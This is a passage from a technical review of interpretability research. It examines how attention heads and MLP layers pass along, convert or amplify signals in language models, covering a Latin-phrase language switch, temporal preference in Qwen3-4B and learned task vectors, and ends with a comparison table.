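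Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the phrase at the last position. No single head in layers 3 to 6 restored more than about 3% of the gap, and the ten best together restored 20% to 25%. With the nine tokens in random order, all of these effects were close to zero. The order of the three whole words mattered much less. Four of the five rearrangements still worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original order, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that heads first join the tokens of each word and then add up the words, in which case this circuit would include a step much like the joining of word pieces.

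Restoring the MLP in the last layer closed about 62% of the gap. Attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, but this varied so much between prompts that further tests could not determine its role. Restoring any one MLP in layers 5 to 30 moved the output 5% to 20% further from French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to context mismatch, since the restored output is added to a residual stream that noise has otherwise corrupted.

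They also conclude that no MLP in these layers adds anything useful to the signal. The patches don't fully support this, because if a mismatch can turn a neutral contribution negative, it can also hide a positive one. Replacing the same MLPs' outputs in the intact run, one at a time and then in groups, would be a better test.

Ordinary damping is another reason to look more closely at the middle layers. If each MLP damped the signal by only 10%, less than Dam and Gopalakrishnan's average for most gated models, 9% of the signal would remain after layers 8 to 30, assuming nothing else wrote along its direction. The signal must therefore lie along directions that these MLPs hardly damp, reach the last MLP much weaker, or be renewed by several components along the way.

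### What the language probe shows

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. They classified English text followed by the Latin phrase as English through most of the middle and late layers, then as French at the very end. Yet replacing the last position's vector at any one of those layers removed the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual direction for language.

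The paper reports that the average difference between French and English vectors was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probe misses the signal, the model has no stable French–English direction, so the signal can't be described as at right angles to one. The paper therefore bases its argument on the interventions. The probe result still shows that a classifier trained on ordinary French can miss a signal that later produces French.

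Noise sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with the phrase replaced by common English words. The result for the last MLP changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the stream at the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Noise had left the heads in layers 4 to 7 without meaningful input, so the signal seemed to arrive later than it does.

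This case fits conversion better than strict amplification. The last MLP turns a signal that doesn't look like French into higher scores for French words, and nobody has measured whether it also writes along the incoming signal's direction. The 62% figure comes from restoring the MLP's whole output, so it also includes the MLP's response to components other than the early heads.

### Temporal preference: attention first, MLPs spread out

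In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They patched the output of each attention layer and each MLP between 71 pairs of prompts, at all positions at once, and measured the effects on a scale where 1 is the full effect.

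| Component | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention, layer 24 | 0.56 |
| Attention, layer 21 | 0.31 |
| MLP, layer 35 | 0.27 |
| MLP, layer 31 | 0.24 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that attention in layers 21 and 24 has two to three times the effect of any MLP, but by these figures layer 24 has about twice the effect of the strongest MLP and layer 21 only slightly more. The 0.56 measures how much replacing layer 24's attention output in an intact run degrades the choice. Restoring that output in a corrupted run recovered only about 0.17, so other components carry much of the same information.

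Comparing peaks could understate the MLPs' total effect, because many small effects across layers 25 to 35 could add up to a large one. Gradient scores from the same study point to heads in layers 21 to 26 and MLP neurons in layers 31 to 35. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as attention gathering the information and MLPs refining it, which would be a relay. But they patched components separately, so they didn't test whether the late MLPs respond to what attention layer 24 wrote. Patching that layer with all later MLPs frozen would show whether they do.

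The MLPs involved can differ between tasks in the same model. In a related task, Qwen had to label goals such as "cook a warm dinner" as short-term or long-term. Attention in layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention layer, but the strongest MLPs were in layers 8 to 11. These layers come before layer 24, so their MLPs can't depend on its output. They may be processing the description of the goal before attention moves the result, as in factual recall. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that part of this circuit may detect achievement vocabulary, since words such as "top" and "professional" appeared mostly in the long-term goals.

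The study also shows two problems with finding a subspace. On prompts without explicit words for time, the top two principal components did not separate short-term from long-term choices, although a linear probe on layer 26 reached 99.2% accuracy. Adding a vector shifted the model's preference most in layers 19 to 22, several layers before the probe worked best. The layer where a concept is easiest to read is therefore not always a good place to intervene on it.

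### Learned task vectors

A task vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) trains such vectors by gradient descent and adds them to the stream at the last position. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 37.8% for vectors taken from the model's own activations.

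They then asked which later components make use of the vector θ, and computed two replacements for it:

```
θ_OV  = Σ W_O W_V θ     (over all later heads)
θ_MLP = Σ MLP(θ)        (over all later MLPs)
```

Yang and colleagues rescaled θ_OV to the length of θ and added it in place of θ at the same layer. This recovered much of the gain in accuracy. Using θ_MLP recovered far less, and adding θ_MLP to θ_OV did no better than θ_OV alone. They conclude that the vector works through the heads' OV circuits and that MLPs don't account for the rest of its effect.

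This is weak evidence against an MLP stage, because MLP(θ) is what an MLP writes when it reads θ alone, whereas in the model it reads θ as part of a full stream vector. The effect of θ in the model is MLP(x + θ) − MLP(x), where x is the rest of the stream vector and the normalisation is included. This difference can be far from MLP(θ). For example, the neuron at "table" would output 1.8 if it read only the head's write, but within the full vector the same write raised its output by 0.8 or not at all, depending on the context.

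The success of θ_OV doesn't rule out a role for the MLPs either. Yang and colleagues add it in the middle of the model, so it passes through every later MLP. If those MLPs amplify or convert it, their contribution is included in the OV result. A direct test would add θ and freeze the later MLPs at the outputs they have without it. Cheng and colleagues came closer to this test by subtracting their refusal vector from the MLPs' inputs.

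The reconstruction with θ_OV also failed on three of the seven other models. The ablation results were more consistent. In all the models, zeroing the 10% of later heads ranked most important by a gradient score hurt accuracy much more than zeroing random heads. So heads clearly matter, but these results don't establish the role of the MLPs.

Yang and colleagues also fitted a single matrix that predicts how θ changes the final stream vector. For most layers, a vector built from this matrix worked as well as θ, so the combined response of the later layers is close to linear. They split the matrix into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors added early rotate strongly towards the words that name the task's answers, while those added late mainly change in length. This rotation is conversion, and the stretch could be amplification or damping. But the matrix covers heads, MLPs and the unchanged part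 of θ that stays in the stream, so we can't use it to attribute either effect to the MLPs.

Even a clear result might not carry over to a relay, because the learned vectors aren't confined to any head's write subspace during training. If optimisation favours directions that later heads pass on well, results from these vectors will overstate how much OV circuits matter for the writes that heads normally make.

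### The cases side by side

| Case | What attention contributes | What the MLPs do | Main test | Size of the effect | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later end years, GPT-2 small | The start year | Raise the scores of later years | Circuit analysis | Mainly in the final MLPs | Conversion |
| Modular addition, two-layer model | Both numbers | Compute their sum | Running the isolated circuit | 99.94% of sums correct | Composition |
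| First token, Llama and Qwen | A fixed linear map of the token itself | Multiply a few coordinates | Weight analysis, switching off five neurons | Growth of several hundred times | Growth in size, with gain along the write unmeasured |
| Language switch, Gaperon-8B | The Latin phrase, through many heads | The last MLP raises French words | Patching single components | 62% of the logit gap | Late conversion |
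| Temporal preference, Qwen3-4B | Information about the choice, mainly in layers 21 and 24 | Contribute across layers 25 to 35 | Patching whole layers | 0.27 at most, against 0.56 for attention | None shown |
| Learned task vectors, Llama 3.1 8B | OV circuits transform an added vector | Unclear | Replacing the vector with reconstructions | No improvement over the OV reconstruction | None shown |
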